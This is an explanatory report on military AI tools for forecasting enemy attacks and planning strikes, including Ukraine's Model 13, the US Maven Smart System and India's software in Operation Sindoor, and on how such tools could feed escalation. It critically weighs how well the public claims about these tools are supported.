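# Military AI for forecasting attacks and planning strikes, and the risk of escalation

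## What forecasting, strike planning and escalation mean

In October 2026 Ukraine and NATO presented two AI models at a defence seminar in Vilnius. One forecasts Russian drone attacks near the front line, and the other proposes and ranks plans for artillery fire. The forecasting model is ready to connect to the Ukrainian army's systems and the artillery model is a prototype in trials, according to a Ukrainian Defence Ministry announcement relayed by InternetUA in *Україна та НАТО створили дві ШІ-моделі для артилерії та прогнозування атак* (2026).

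Attack forecasting means estimating the chance, place, time or type of a future enemy attack. Strike planning means choosing and ranking targets, weapons, routes and timing for an attack that a person must still approve. Tools for either job are decision-support systems. A report for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines these as computerised tools whose analyses, recommendations and predictions inform a human decision. Autonomous weapons differ because they select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them.

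Such tools may be unsafe even if a person stays in charge of the decision. A wrong forecast, or a plan produced faster than anyone can examine it, might push two states into a larger war than either wanted. To judge that risk, readers first need to know where in a strike the software is used, and then some terms from the study of escalation.

### One strike, stage by stage

Armed forces divide a strike into different phases. US Army doctrine has four (decide, detect, deliver, assess) and the American services jointly use six, as Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* explains. The work is much the same however it is divided. Staff collect data, analyse it, forecast what the enemy will do, draw up a target list and make a plan. A commander then approves the plan, forces attack, and analysts assess the damage.

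*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war, follows a fictional strike involving technology that the group says advanced militaries already use. Airwars wrote the story to show what can go wrong, so it is more useful for understanding where AI is used in a strike than for estimating how often it fails.

An army first collects data on an enemy town from satellites, phone networks and hacked cameras. Software scans the satellite images for changes and, over a month, flags twelve sites, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The army then draws a virtual fence around the building and tracks every phone that crosses it. AI does most of the analysis at this stage because there is too much material for any staff to review. Its typical error is to flag ordinary change as a threat.

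Then a phone inside the fence sends a text message. Software intercepts and translates it, and the translation contains the words "launching soon". The analyst cannot read the dialect and the duty translator is away, but the phrase triggers an emergency protocol. This is the crudest form of attack forecasting, in which a single machine-read signal leads to the belief that an attack is imminent. A statistical forecast, like that of the Ukrainian drone model, instead draws on past attacks, weather and the current situation. Either kind can set the deadline for the decisions that follow, which in the story leaves the analyst three minutes.

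The target list comes next. The software matches the phone to a thirty-year-old man and rates, from 1 to 10, how likely he is to belong to the enemy force. He gets a 7, the cut-off for a combatant. The evidence includes his social media posts, his contacts and three trips near an enemy base. The analyst reads only part of the evidence and confirms the score.

A planned air campaign moves more slowly. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a US cycle in which target selection alone takes about 24 hours and produces a ranked list. Staff have mostly built that list in spreadsheets and slides, so a planner with an old copy can strike a site that colleagues have already moved to the no-strike list. Software that keeps everyone on the current version would prevent that kind of error, though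 it might introduce others.

To turn the list into a plan, staff match targets to weapons, weapons to aircraft, and aircraft to crews, escorts and refuelling tankers. Each complete option they give a commander is called a course of action. The whole American cycle takes 72 hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software suits the scheduling very well, since parcel companies solve the same routing problem every day, but they doubt that it can reliably choose the weapons and tactics for each target. For urgent targets, like the trucks in the Airwars story, commanders bypass this cycle and use the few aircraft they keep on alert.

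Human approval is a safeguard only to the extent that the person can check the software's recommendation. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that these systems shape the choice before a person reviews it. In the Airwars case, software has by then flagged the building, translated the message and scored the man. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, further weakens the review. Commanders are also legally accountable for whether an attack was necessary and proportionate. The Modern War Institute article describes a naval engineering study that rejected random forests, a technique that combines the votes of many decision trees, because its answers could not be explained. Airwars lists random forests among the methods militaries use to identify combatants by their contacts. If both accounts are right,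 some officers are approving classifications without being given the reasons for them.

Once a human has approved an attack, software can pass target data and fire orders to artillery units. The US military's main AI-enabled targeting and planning platform, Palantir's Maven Smart System, does this. After the strike, AI helps interpret images of the site to assess the damage, and the results are used to draw up the next target list. A mistake about what one strike destroyed can therefore affect the choice of targets for the next.

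AI can therefore be used at every stage, though as a collection of separate tools. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence institute RUSI, corrects the common picture of one machine that turns raw data into an approved target. The degree of automation differs from task to task, so "AI chose the target" could describe several quite different arrangements.

### How conflicts escalate

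*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study for the US Air Force by the American research organisation RAND, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. These thresholds are a matter of perception, so a single missile of a new type may cross one even if a month of heavier shelling did not.

Deliberate escalation is the simplest case. A state knowingly crosses a line and expects to gain by it. Germany, for example, began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to break the British economy. It gained less than it hoped, and the United States entered the war much sooner than Germany expected.

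Accidental escalation comes from an error or malfunction. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, and that raid helped lead Germany to bomb British cities for months.

Inadvertent escalation lies between the two. It happens when one side deliberately does something that it does not expect the enemy to see as crossing a line. In 1950 United Nations forces drove north into Korea after expelling the North Korean invaders. Their leaders had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China intervened, and the war went on for two more years. Even with hindsight, historians long assumed that the approach to the Yalu river, on the Chinese border, had provoked Beijing. Later work in Chinese records, which RAND cites, points to the crossing of the 38th parallel, much further south.

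The political scientist Barry Posen gave the idea its standard form in an article, *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), and then a book, *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992). Posen asked what would happen in a conventional war between NATO and the Soviet bloc. For ordinary military reasons, NATO would attack Soviet air-defence radars and hunt submarines in the Arctic. But losing the radars would damage Moscow's early warning, and some of the submarines carried the missiles it counted on for retaliation. Soviet leaders might conclude that they would soon be helpless against a nuclear first strike, and fire while they still could. This could happen without any equipment failing or anyone in NATO choosing nuclear war. In 2019 the Pentagon acknowledged a similar danger with China. Attacks on the command centres of China's conventional missiles could also degrade its nuclear command and create "use-or-lose"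 pressure, as Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation* recounts.

The MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few wars have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. This is compatible with Posen's argument, because Beijing authorised its entry into Korea in response to an inadvertent provocation.

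The distinction matters for AI because each kind of escalation has a different remedy. Threats can deter deliberate escalation but do little against the inadvertent kind, because a government that does not know it is near a line cannot weigh the consequences of crossing it. Someone has to tell it where the line is. Accidents call for training, discipline and clear rules of engagement. A misidentified target could cause accidental escalation, whether a person or a program made the mistake. Strike planning can also cause inadvertent escalation even when it works as intended. In Bosnia in 1995, NATO planners picked Tomahawk cruise missiles for one target purely because they suited the job, and Serb leaders took the first use of such missiles as a major escalation. Software that ranks plans by range, ammunition and expected damage would not flag that problem unless someone had built in a check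 for it. That gap could matter a great deal in a crisis, though it hardly matters for artillery in a war already at full intensity.

Escalation can also be vertical or horizontal. Vertical escalation means more violence, through new weapons or new kinds of target. Horizontal escalation means more places or parties, as when Iraq fired missiles at Israel during the 1991 Gulf War. Many acts are both. *Back to the Brink*, from the Dutch strategic studies centre HCSS, compares vertical escalation to climbing a ladder and horizontal escalation to stepping off it sideways. RAND is wary of the ladder comparison because climbing takes effort, and states often escalate without meaning to. It prefers to compare escalation to a steep mountainside, where slipping further down is easier than getting back up.

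Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first. Forecasts of attack and better strike planning can both upset it, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a government puts its loss at 100 if it is struck first, 60 if it strikes first and zero if there is peace. If it waits, its expected loss is 100 × *p*, where *p* is the probability that the enemy will attack. Striking first therefore looks better once the government thinks an attack is more than 60 per cent likely. If better planning cuts the loss from striking first to 30, that threshold falls to 30 per cent. If the loss from striking first is as great as the loss from being struck, no forecast makes striking first worthwhile.

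Real governments do not do this calculation, but it shows how forecasting and strike-planning tools can affect the decision to strike first. Forecasts change *p*, and a false alarm raises it even though the enemy has done nothing. Strike planning can change the expected losses from striking first. Pre-emption, which means striking first because an enemy attack seems imminent, becomes more tempting when *p* rises or those expected losses fall. RAND adds that new nuclear powers are especially exposed, since they usually lack weapons that would survive a first strike.

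### How far to trust a report

Most of what the public knows about AI in recent wars comes from people with a stake in it. Even Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who have studied Maven closely, acknowledge that classification limits what they can learn about the systems now in use.

Official statements about a government's own forces are good evidence that those forces use AI for a given task, but weaker evidence that it works well. According to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the 2026 war with Iran, confirmed on the record that American forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, though he did not name them. Cooper was in a position to know this. In the same statement, he promised that humans would always make the final decisions and praised the tools' speed, claims that any commander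 would like the public to believe.

Anonymous leaks can fill such gaps and may expose what officials want to hide. But readers cannot judge the source's access or motive, so a leak deserves moderate trust at most until a document or an independent second source supports it. Careful writers say when a claim comes from press accounts of this sort. RUSI, for instance, says only that "according to reporting", Anthropic's language model Claude was used inside Maven during the Iran war.

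A vendor's claim shows what a product is meant to do. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a June 2025 demonstration in which Palantir's targeting software scanned unstructured data for signs of civilians near a target. A sales demonstration like this establishes that the function exists, but not how many civilians the software would miss in a real city.

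Claims about the enemy deserve the least trust, because the speaker usually knows less and has more reason to distort. When a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the Trump administration at first blamed Iran without offering evidence. RUSI treats the strike as American. In late March, Chatham House found no confirmation of whether AI was involved, while RUSI judged that AI-enabled tools were "almost certainly" involved somewhere in the tracking, modelling or choice of weapon. RUSI's judgement is an informed inference and should carry less weight than an admission.

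Press accounts also tend to run together four stages in the life of a tool.

| Status | Meaning | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Developed | A working model or prototype exists | A demonstration, or delivery to a customer |
| Tested | Someone has tried it on real data or in an exercise | Results, ideally with error rates |
| Fielded | Units have it on their own systems for regular work | Licences, user numbers, training |
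| Used in a strike | Its output went into an actual attack | A named tool tied to a named operation or target |

*Ukraine-NATO AI built to forecast Russia's front-line drone attacks* (Vivdych, 2026) accurately describes the drone model as "ready to plug into the army", meaning tested but not yet fielded. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (2026) is less precise. Its subtitle says an AI model is "Supporting Ukraine", but the text describes a tool still being added to DELTA, Ukraine's digital battlefield-management system, "for eventual use". The command also calls the work a signal to Russian forces that NATO's partners can watch them, which gives it a motive to make the tool sound closer to use than it is.

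Maven's history is better documented. Its first trial with the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, in August 2020, did not go especially well. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that it was central to the corps' targeting by 2022, and that every US combatant command had licences by early 2026. Their account of its use in the Iran war relies on news stories and the military's general statements about AI tools. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) is more specific, reporting that AI helped to synthesise intelligence, prioritise targets and build strike packages in a campaign that hit more than 13,000 targets. It also lists Ukraine, Gaza and Venezuela as places where AI has been used in real operations. That description could cover anything from translating an intercepted message to choosing what to bomb.

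## Reports of AI used to forecast enemy attacks

Most public reports of AI built to forecast attacks come from Ukraine, and the best-known accuracy figure comes from India. None of the announcements includes a false-alarm rate, and many conflate forecasting with detection. A detector finds a drone already in the air or a tank already in a photograph, while a forecast concerns something that has not happened yet. DELTA already has a detector, the Vezha module, which marks Russian vehicles in satellite images, drone video and radio signals, according to 24 Kanal's *Україна залучить ШІ до прогнозування ударів російських дронів* (2026). Several projects that newspapers describe as "predicting" Russian attacks are mostly detectors, with forecasting as a goal.

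### Model 13

The forecasting tool that Ukraine and NATO showed in Vilnius is code-named Model 13. NATO's Allied Command Transformation built it with the Ukrainian armed forces, with help from the joint NATO–Ukraine analysis and training centre, JATEC. It uses past data, the weather and the current battlefield situation to estimate how intensively Russia will use drones near the line of contact, which types it will use, and in which areas and time windows.

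A supply column could use the predicted time window to decide when to drive, and a brigade could use the predicted area to decide where to put its interceptors. The type of attack matters because jamming stops a radio-controlled drone but not one controlled through a fibre-optic cable.

*AI to predict Russian drone flight paths attracts $5 million in investment* (Laichter, 2026) reports that Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted more than 43,000 Russian tactical drones neutralised in October 2026, or about 1,400 a day. Drone use on this scale makes it easy to see why soldiers want forecasts, but it also makes the forecasts hard to judge. A prediction of "attacks tomorrow in this sector" would nearly always be right but would give troops no new information.

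The usefulness of a forecast depends on how narrow it is. According to the fullest version of the ministry's announcement, in Ko.com.ua's *Україна і НАТО розробили АІ-моделі для прогнозування атак БпЛА* (2026), the model works out its four estimates "with high probability". This version gives no figure for that probability, the size of the areas or the length of the time windows. A correct forecast for five kilometres of front over two hours is far more useful than a correct one for fifty kilometres over a day. A fair test would also compare Model 13 with the simplest possible forecast, that tomorrow will be like today.

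*Україна та НАТО розробили штучний інтелект для прогнозування атак дронів і планування артилерії* (2026), in which Glavnoe.in.ua relayed an account from the Ukrainian General Staff, describes developers checking the model on real data sets, then refining it and preparing it for integration. The term "data sets" suggests they used stored records rather than live predictions that troops acted on. It is also unclear from this sequence whether anyone checked the refined version again. About 30 NATO experts and Ukrainian military analysts attended the Vilnius seminar, so people outside the development team have at least seen the tool, but their attendance doesn't show that they tested it.

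As of October 2026, Model 13 had therefore been tested but not fielded. Which system it will go into is also less certain than some headlines suggest. 24 Kanal notes that Business Insider assumed it would be DELTA, but the ministry mentioned only the armed forces' "situational awareness systems".

Pai Defence, a British-Ukrainian start-up that makes drone-detecting sensors, announced in November 2026 that it had raised $5 million. It plans to spend the money partly on developing software to forecast where enemy drones will go and partly on wider sensor coverage. The forecasts would use the flight records its sensors collect, more than 100,000 so far, and are meant to give warning early enough to be useful. "A detector's beep when the drone is almost overhead is far too late," its chief executive, Tonia Zakorchemna, said in the press release that Laichter quotes. The company says its detector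 has been through combat tests and is ready for mass production, but the forecasting software has yet to be developed.

### NATO's model of Russian movements

NATO Allied Command Transformation also has a separate model. Talia Beech, a technical adviser at the command, first wrote it to study where endangered birds gather and how many there are. In June 2026 the command described how Beech had applied it to operational data. Beech said that, in simple terms, Russian forces have taken the place of the birds.

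The command describes the model's input data only as operational. The model shows the patterns, density and direction of Russian activity over time and space, but does not track individual soldiers or vehicles.

Whether this counts as attack forecasting is debatable. Density and direction could help an analyst guess where an attack is coming, but the command does not claim that the model predicts attacks. Model 13 is described as a forecasting tool, but for drones rather than forces in general, and the October reports about it do not mention birds. The two models have the same maker and the same partner, JATEC, but without better evidence they are best counted as separate tools.

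In Beech's view, "the science stayed the same" when the subject changed. That is plausible for the mathematics of density and movement, but less so for behaviour. Unlike a flock of birds, an army that believes the enemy can read its patterns has good reason to change or fake them. A model that worked well on last year's movements might therefore do worse on next year's. The command has published no accuracy figures that would show whether this has happened.

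Engineers were still connecting the model to DELTA in June. DELTA has more than 200,000 users, so the model could spread quickly once it is connected.

### Palantir and the air attacks on Ukrainian cities

Unlike the small drones used at the front, Russian missiles and long-range Shahed drones fly hundreds of kilometres to reach power stations and cities. A defender with too few interceptors needs to know which region to cover each night. NV's *Ukraine plans AI air defense to stop Russia's terror* reports that on 18 January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, signed an agreement with Palantir that was meant to help with that decision.

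Ukraine and Palantir have put millions of sensor readings and images from almost four years of war into a secure platform, the Brave1 Dataroom, where developers can train AI models. The models are meant to anticipate Russian strikes and guide cheap interceptors onto incoming drones. This account originates with the Washington Post, whose writer travelled with Louis Mosley, a Palantir executive vice-president. Citing the Post, Kohanets reports in *Ukraine and Palantir Aim to Build a Nationwide AI Air-Defense Framework* a target of a nationwide autonomous air-defence system within six months.

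Forecasting became less prominent almost at once. Hubina (2026) reported in *Ukraine launches platform for testing AI models based on frontline data* that when the government announced the Dataroom on 20 January, it described systems that detect and intercept Russian assets without human intervention. Lunden (2026) reported in *Palantir and Ukraine's Brave1 have built a new AI "Dataroom"* that the first project was technology to detect and intercept drones, which, like the systems the government described, does not require predicting an attack.

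In May, after meeting Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, Fedorov listed the results of four years of cooperation, including a system for detailed analysis of Russian air strikes. The ministry then set out its objectives, which included using AI "to predict and counter air threats". LB.ua's *Ukraine and Palantir develop AI-powered system for detailed analysis* (2026) reports both lists. They are the clearest evidence that Ukraine had software to analyze past air attacks, but that predicting future ones was still a goal. By then, more than 100 companies were training over 80 models in the Dataroom, all of which Fedorov described as being for detection and interception.

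Ukraine's air defences improved over this period. The Insider's *General AI*, an overview from August 2026, reports that the share of Shaheds shot down rose from 83 to 91 per cent in six months. Ukraine was also bringing in large numbers of interceptor drones, which The Insider treats as part of a new layered defence. No one quoted there attributes the gain to forecasts, so the overview doesn't show that the Palantir project contributed to it. Fedorov, the plan's chief advocate, has since resigned as minister.

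### The Defense AI Center A1

In March 2026 Ukraine's Defence Ministry opened a military AI centre called A1, with support from the British government. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Creates UK-Backed “A1” AI Hub to Develop EW-Resistant Drones* lists four tasks for the centre. The first is "predictive analytics", which the article describes as analysing front-line data to predict enemy movements and actions. The others are autonomous systems, the automation of paperwork and new weapons.

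The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defense AI Center “A1”* describes A1's early work on common standards for the quality, protection and use of battlefield data, and calls these standards the foundation for forecasting. This is probably the right place to begin, because inconsistent records can mislead a model. If one brigade logs a drone strike by its launch point and another by its point of impact, a model trained on both sets of records will learn false patterns.

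Three months after the opening, the centre's head, Danylo Tsvok, said in LB.ua's interview *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (2026) that AI could "model and predict situations that may arise on the battlefield". He also said that A1 was still in a development phase and that it was too early to name its precise areas of work. Asked how the centre would measure success, Tsvok said that A1 and the units it worked with were still deciding, but mentioned the speed and accuracy of strikes, and Russian losses, for which the target is 50,000 a month. None of these would show whether a forecast was right, because a unit with more drones could hit more targets in a month even if the predictions were poor.

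Tsvok also said that A1 leaves the final decision to a person, which would make its forecasting decision support, though the centre also develops autonomous weapons.

Later reports make larger claims on weaker evidence. Defense Mirror's *Ukrainian MoD, Palantir Tech Developing Drone Detection Models Using Russian War Data* lists forecasting enemy actions within DELTA among the military uses of AI, but the list doesn't show whether the forecasting is in use or has only been ordered. In September, *Battlefield Intelligence Analysis Drives Ukraine's SPECTR* (Cross, 2026) reported that A1 had begun field tests of a platform called SPECTR on the 25th. The platform reportedly combines past strike locations and data on where troops assemble with drone video and satellite images, and gives commanders predictions before enemy formations move. If this is accurate, SPECTR is the most ambitious of the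 Ukrainian tools. But the report comes from a small AI news site and needs confirmation from the ministry or a unit that has tried the platform.

### India and the 94 per cent

Unlike in any of the Ukrainian cases, a senior Indian officer has said on the record that the army used the software in combat. India and Pakistan fought from 7 to 10 May 2025 in a conflict that India calls Operation Sindoor. That October, Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who had run the Indian Army's information systems during the fighting, briefed reporters in New Delhi on AI's role.

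The system's main input was 26 years of electronic intelligence. Indian agencies had stored the radio emissions and frequency signatures of Pakistani equipment, along with each piece's movements and unit. The army combined this archive with live feeds from drones, radars, satellites and other sensors. According to The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets*, Sahni said the system showed the army where on the border a given gun or missile unit "would be located", with 94 per cent accuracy.

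This falls short of forecasting an attack, because knowing where a missile unit is does not show whether or when it will fire. The phrase "would be located" might mean that the software predicted where units were going to move, or only that it inferred where they already were from partial signals. Sahni's description fits the second reading at least as well. The software mainly helped the army find targets. It also provided some warning, since guns that move up to the border may be about to shoot.

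Several outlets reported the 94 per cent figure, which makes it look better supported than it is, because they all attended or drew on the same briefing. Their accounts still differ. Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) quotes Sahni as claiming "over 90 per cent accuracy" and applies the figure to tracking the adversary's sensors, while The Tribune applies it to locating guns and missile units.

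The difference matters because "94 per cent accurate" can describe very different tools. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Pakistan had 100 missile units near the border. If software named 50 positions and 47 were right, 94 per cent of the positions it named would be correct, but it would have missed 53 units. Other software might find 94 of the 100 units but also name 200 places that had none. That could also be called 94 per cent accurate, but about two out of three shells fired at the positions it named would hit empty ground or something other than a missile unit. The figure might instead measure only how often the software matched a radio signal to the right type of equipment. Sahni did not say which measure the figure referred to.

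The reports of the briefing also did not say how close a position had to be to count as correct, though an error of a kilometre would make artillery miss. It is also unclear how the army determined which positions were correct. The sites were in Pakistan and the fighting lasted four days, so Indian officers could hardly have inspected them. They would have had to rely on their own satellites and drones, some of which had supplied the software's data. No outside body has checked the figure, and there was no comparison with experienced analysts using the same 26 years of records without AI, who might have done nearly as well.

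The Tribune also reports that the army modified its electronic intelligence application "in record time" during the operation. That may be a real achievement, but it adds to the doubt because it means some of the software in use was days old. The method also relies on detecting emissions, so a missile crew that keeps radio silence, or a decoy that transmits in its place, could defeat it.

Sahni also said the army used AI for planning. It brought together 23 applications to form one picture of operations, intelligence and supplies. AI merged data from different sensors and helped assess threats and review the previous three hours' events. Staff at the joint control centre used heat maps to decide where resources should go. One application, built with the national weather service, forecast wind and other conditions up to 200 kilometres inside enemy territory, which gunners need for long-range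 fire. Rediff reports that it forecast 72 hours ahead, while ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India’s first AI-enabled operation* gives 48. ThePrint also reports that humans stayed in the loop and that AI shortened the army's "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it. Sahni gave no before-and-after times to show by how much.

India's army says it used its software in a strike, the last of the stages set out earlier. Sahni ran the systems and named both the tools and the operation, so there is little reason to doubt that the army used them. The accuracy figure deserves much less confidence, because Sahni was responsible for the systems and gave the figure five months after the fighting, at a briefing that also promised a military language model within six months.

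### The warning that failed on 7 October 2023

Few armies have watched any territory as closely as Israel watched Gaza, yet Hamas surprised it on 7 October 2023, when Hamas fighters broke through the border fence and killed about 1,200 people in Israel. The attack is an obvious case for studying how well technical intelligence can warn of attacks.

Israel had intelligence about Hamas's October 2023 attack before it happened. In *Israel Knew Hamas's Attack Plan More Than a Year Ago*, published in the New York Times in November 2023, Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman reported that Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas battle plan of about 40 pages. The plan called for a rocket barrage, drones to knock out the cameras and automatic guns along the border, and gunmen crossing by paraglider, on motorcycles and on foot. Officers judged that Hamas was not capable of carrying it out. In July 2023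 an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel in the division responsible for Gaza called the scenario imaginary.

In February 2025 the Israeli army published the findings of its own inquiry, which similarly concluded that the army had misread Hamas's intentions and underestimated its capabilities. Commanders believed that Hamas preferred governing Gaza to a large war, and that they would have ample warning if this changed. On the night before the attack, Israeli intelligence noticed that Hamas operatives had activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards, but officers found a harmless explanation for this too.

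Reliance on technology contributed to the failure, but so did a human decision about what to monitor. The border defences depended heavily on remote cameras and guns, which Hamas disabled with cheap drones, much as its plan had proposed. In another New York Times investigation, *How Years of Israeli Failures on Hamas Led to a Devastating Attack* (2023), Bergman, Mark Mazzetti and Maria Abi-Habib reported that Unit 8200 had stopped listening to Hamas fighters' hand-held radios a year before the attack because it thought the work was a waste of effort.

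The evidence on AI is more limited. Elizabeth Dwoskin reported in the Washington Post in December 2024, in *Israel built an 'AI factory' for war*, that some insiders blamed Unit 8200's turn towards AI and engineering for weakening an older culture in which junior analysts could take a warning straight to senior commanders. Their argument is about staffing and attention, and it may be right, though they had lost an internal dispute and so had reason to make it. Neither the army's published findings nor these newspaper investigations describe commanders receiving an AI forecast that no attack was coming.

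A good forecasting model might have helped if someone had built it to weigh the captured plan and the exercises. A model trained on Hamas's past behaviour would more likely have been wrong in the same way as the officers, because the record included years of rockets, small raids and tunnels but no invasion by thousands of fighters.

### Tonight's drones and next year's war

A tactical forecast estimates where, when or how an enemy will attack in fighting that is already under way. A strategic forecast estimates whether a state, or an armed group such as Hamas, will start a war or greatly widen one. Nearly all documented wartime uses of AI are tactical, as are most planned uses. A1's task of predicting enemy "actions" could include decisions taken in Moscow, but its officials give only battlefield examples.

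Data is one reason. Pai Defence has 100,000 drone flights to learn from. Two rival states may have fought three or four wars, each under different leaders and with different weapons. Statistical methods need many similar cases, and there are few similar wars. (How rarely wars begin also affects how many false alarms to expect, which belongs with the test results.)

Tactical forecasts can also be checked quickly. If a model predicts heavy drone use in one sector overnight, its developers can see by morning whether it was right, and do the same the next day. A warning of war may take years to check, and the result may still be ambiguous. If a government mobilises after such a warning and no attack follows, the forecast may have been wrong, or the mobilisation may have deterred the enemy. War is also hard to forecast because it can depend on a choice that a leader has not yet made. Weather and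 past flight paths can help predict overnight drone use, but they provide no information about that choice.

The consequences of error differ just as much. A false alarm from Model 13 might send interceptors to the wrong stretch of front or delay a supply column, and soldiers could die as a result. But it could hardly start a war, because Russia and Ukraine are already in the fifth year of one. A false strategic alarm would make a government think an attack was more likely while it was still at peace, and so could help start a war.

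India's software does not fit neatly into this division, because it was tactical but India used it in a crisis between two nuclear-armed states, which ended in a ceasefire after four days. Knowing where Pakistan's missile units are makes it easier to destroy them first, though it does not make a Pakistani attack look any more likely. Being able to destroy them lowers the expected loss from striking first, which is the other half of the calculation about pre-emption. Pakistani commanders who believed the 94 per cent figure would have reason to worry, whether or not it is true.

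## US strike planning with the Maven Smart System

US forces used the Maven Smart System in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The system covers the work from the first sensor reading to the order to fire, whereas India's software mainly helped its army find Pakistani equipment. The fullest public account of how Maven works is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. It relies on Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and *Project Maven*, a recent book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Much of that material comes from people who built, sold or bought the system.

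Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 as a small experiment to help analysts get through drone video. It produced a platform called the Maven Smart System, and the programme's other products, such as image-recognition software, feed into that platform. Newspapers often call both the programme and the platform "Maven".

### From sensor to strike

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected its version of Maven to 179 data sources in 2024, by Manson's count, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The sources include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Many use incompatible formats, and analysts used to compare printouts from terminals in different places. Maven puts everything on one map, which officers like because it saves them time collecting data. Drew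 Cukor, a retired Marine colonel who led Project Maven in its early days and still advocates for it, roughly estimated in March 2026 that staff had once spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

Computer-vision models, which are programs trained on labelled pictures to recognise objects, then search the images. When a model finds a possible target, it draws a yellow box around it on the user's screen. People could not search all the images alone. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to look through the images the company's satellites took in one day.

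Next, a person checks the label. CSIS describes this step as quick and argues that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, but it offers no evidence that rigour is maintained, such as how often reviewers overturn a label. A reviewer can see that a yellow box surrounds a bus and not a missile launcher, but may not be able to tell from the picture alone that a database lists the wrong occupant for a building.

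Once the user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user compares these options by time to strike, distance and fuel. None of these criteria covers how the enemy might interpret the choice of weapon, which was the problem with the Tomahawks in Bosnia. Maven may check for this, but CSIS does not mention it.

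The user then sends the order from the same screen and uses the same sensors to judge the damage. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work had previously taken eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand.

Public knowledge of this last part of the sequence, from selecting a target to assessing the damage, comes largely from demonstrations. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) describes one in which a Pentagon official told viewers that Maven "magically" turns a threat into a set of options for a commander.

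Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Palantir says the number doubles every six months. CSIS infers from this rate that it would have about 80,000 users by May 2026. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a programme of record, which gives it a formal place in the Pentagon's budget.

### What language models add

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let staff work with Maven in ordinary English. Palantir connects the models to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. Up to the Iran war, the model was Anthropic's Claude, which Palantir agreed in November 2024 to bring onto classified networks. Anthropic and the Pentagon have since fallen out over limits on its use.

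Staff can very probably question the system in plain language and get summaries back. These are its simplest functions, and the ones with the best evidence. Palantir's documents list a tool called Maven Threads, which answers questions about files that a user uploads, and another for building assistants with access to an organisation's data. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Claude quickly scans and summarises relevant documents.

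It is less certain whether the US military uses Maven to draft courses of action. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst asks an assistant about battlefield conditions, receives several proposed plans, and acts on parts of one in the same window. The scenario was hypothetical and the capabilities were still planned. A Palantir blog post from March 2026 describes a similar AI agent that takes in detections from drones and recommends next steps. Beyond such demonstrations, the main evidence comes from Sean Batir, Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency until 2025. He told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent, develop courses of action and find patterns over time in thousands of detections.

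Albergotti's account from March 2026 conflicts with this. It describes suggesting strategies as something Palantir hopes the models will do but they cannot do yet. Both accounts could be true if the models draft plans that planners rarely use, but nobody has said how often planners use them. Interpreting intent is harder still. Israeli officers misjudged Hamas's intent, and Batir gave no measure of how well a model interprets intent.

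An anonymous official at the same agency told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the two gains multiply, targeting is now fifty times faster. It is unclear which part of targeting the official meant. Finding a vehicle in an image could easily become fifty times faster without the same gain in deciding whether to destroy it.

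Before the Iran war, press reports linked Claude to the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, by American forces on 3 January 2026. CSIS dates the raid to February, when the reports about Claude appeared. According to those reports, the military used the model through an unnamed Palantir system, which may not have been Maven. The reports don't establish whether Claude summarised intelligence in the weeks beforehand, helped to plan the raid itself, or did something else.

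### The war with Iran

US Central Command's official count was 1,000 targets struck on the opening day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Vision of Humanity. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) says the campaign reached 13,000 earlier, after one month. Central Command's figures average about 320 targets a day, which agrees with a CSIS estimate that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks.

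The first day was therefore about three times as busy as an average day, as one would expect if staff had prepared its target list in advance. CSIS calls the total a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven but does not explain the comparison. The number of targets an air force can strike in a day also depends on how many aircraft and missiles it has in place and how long it has had to prepare.

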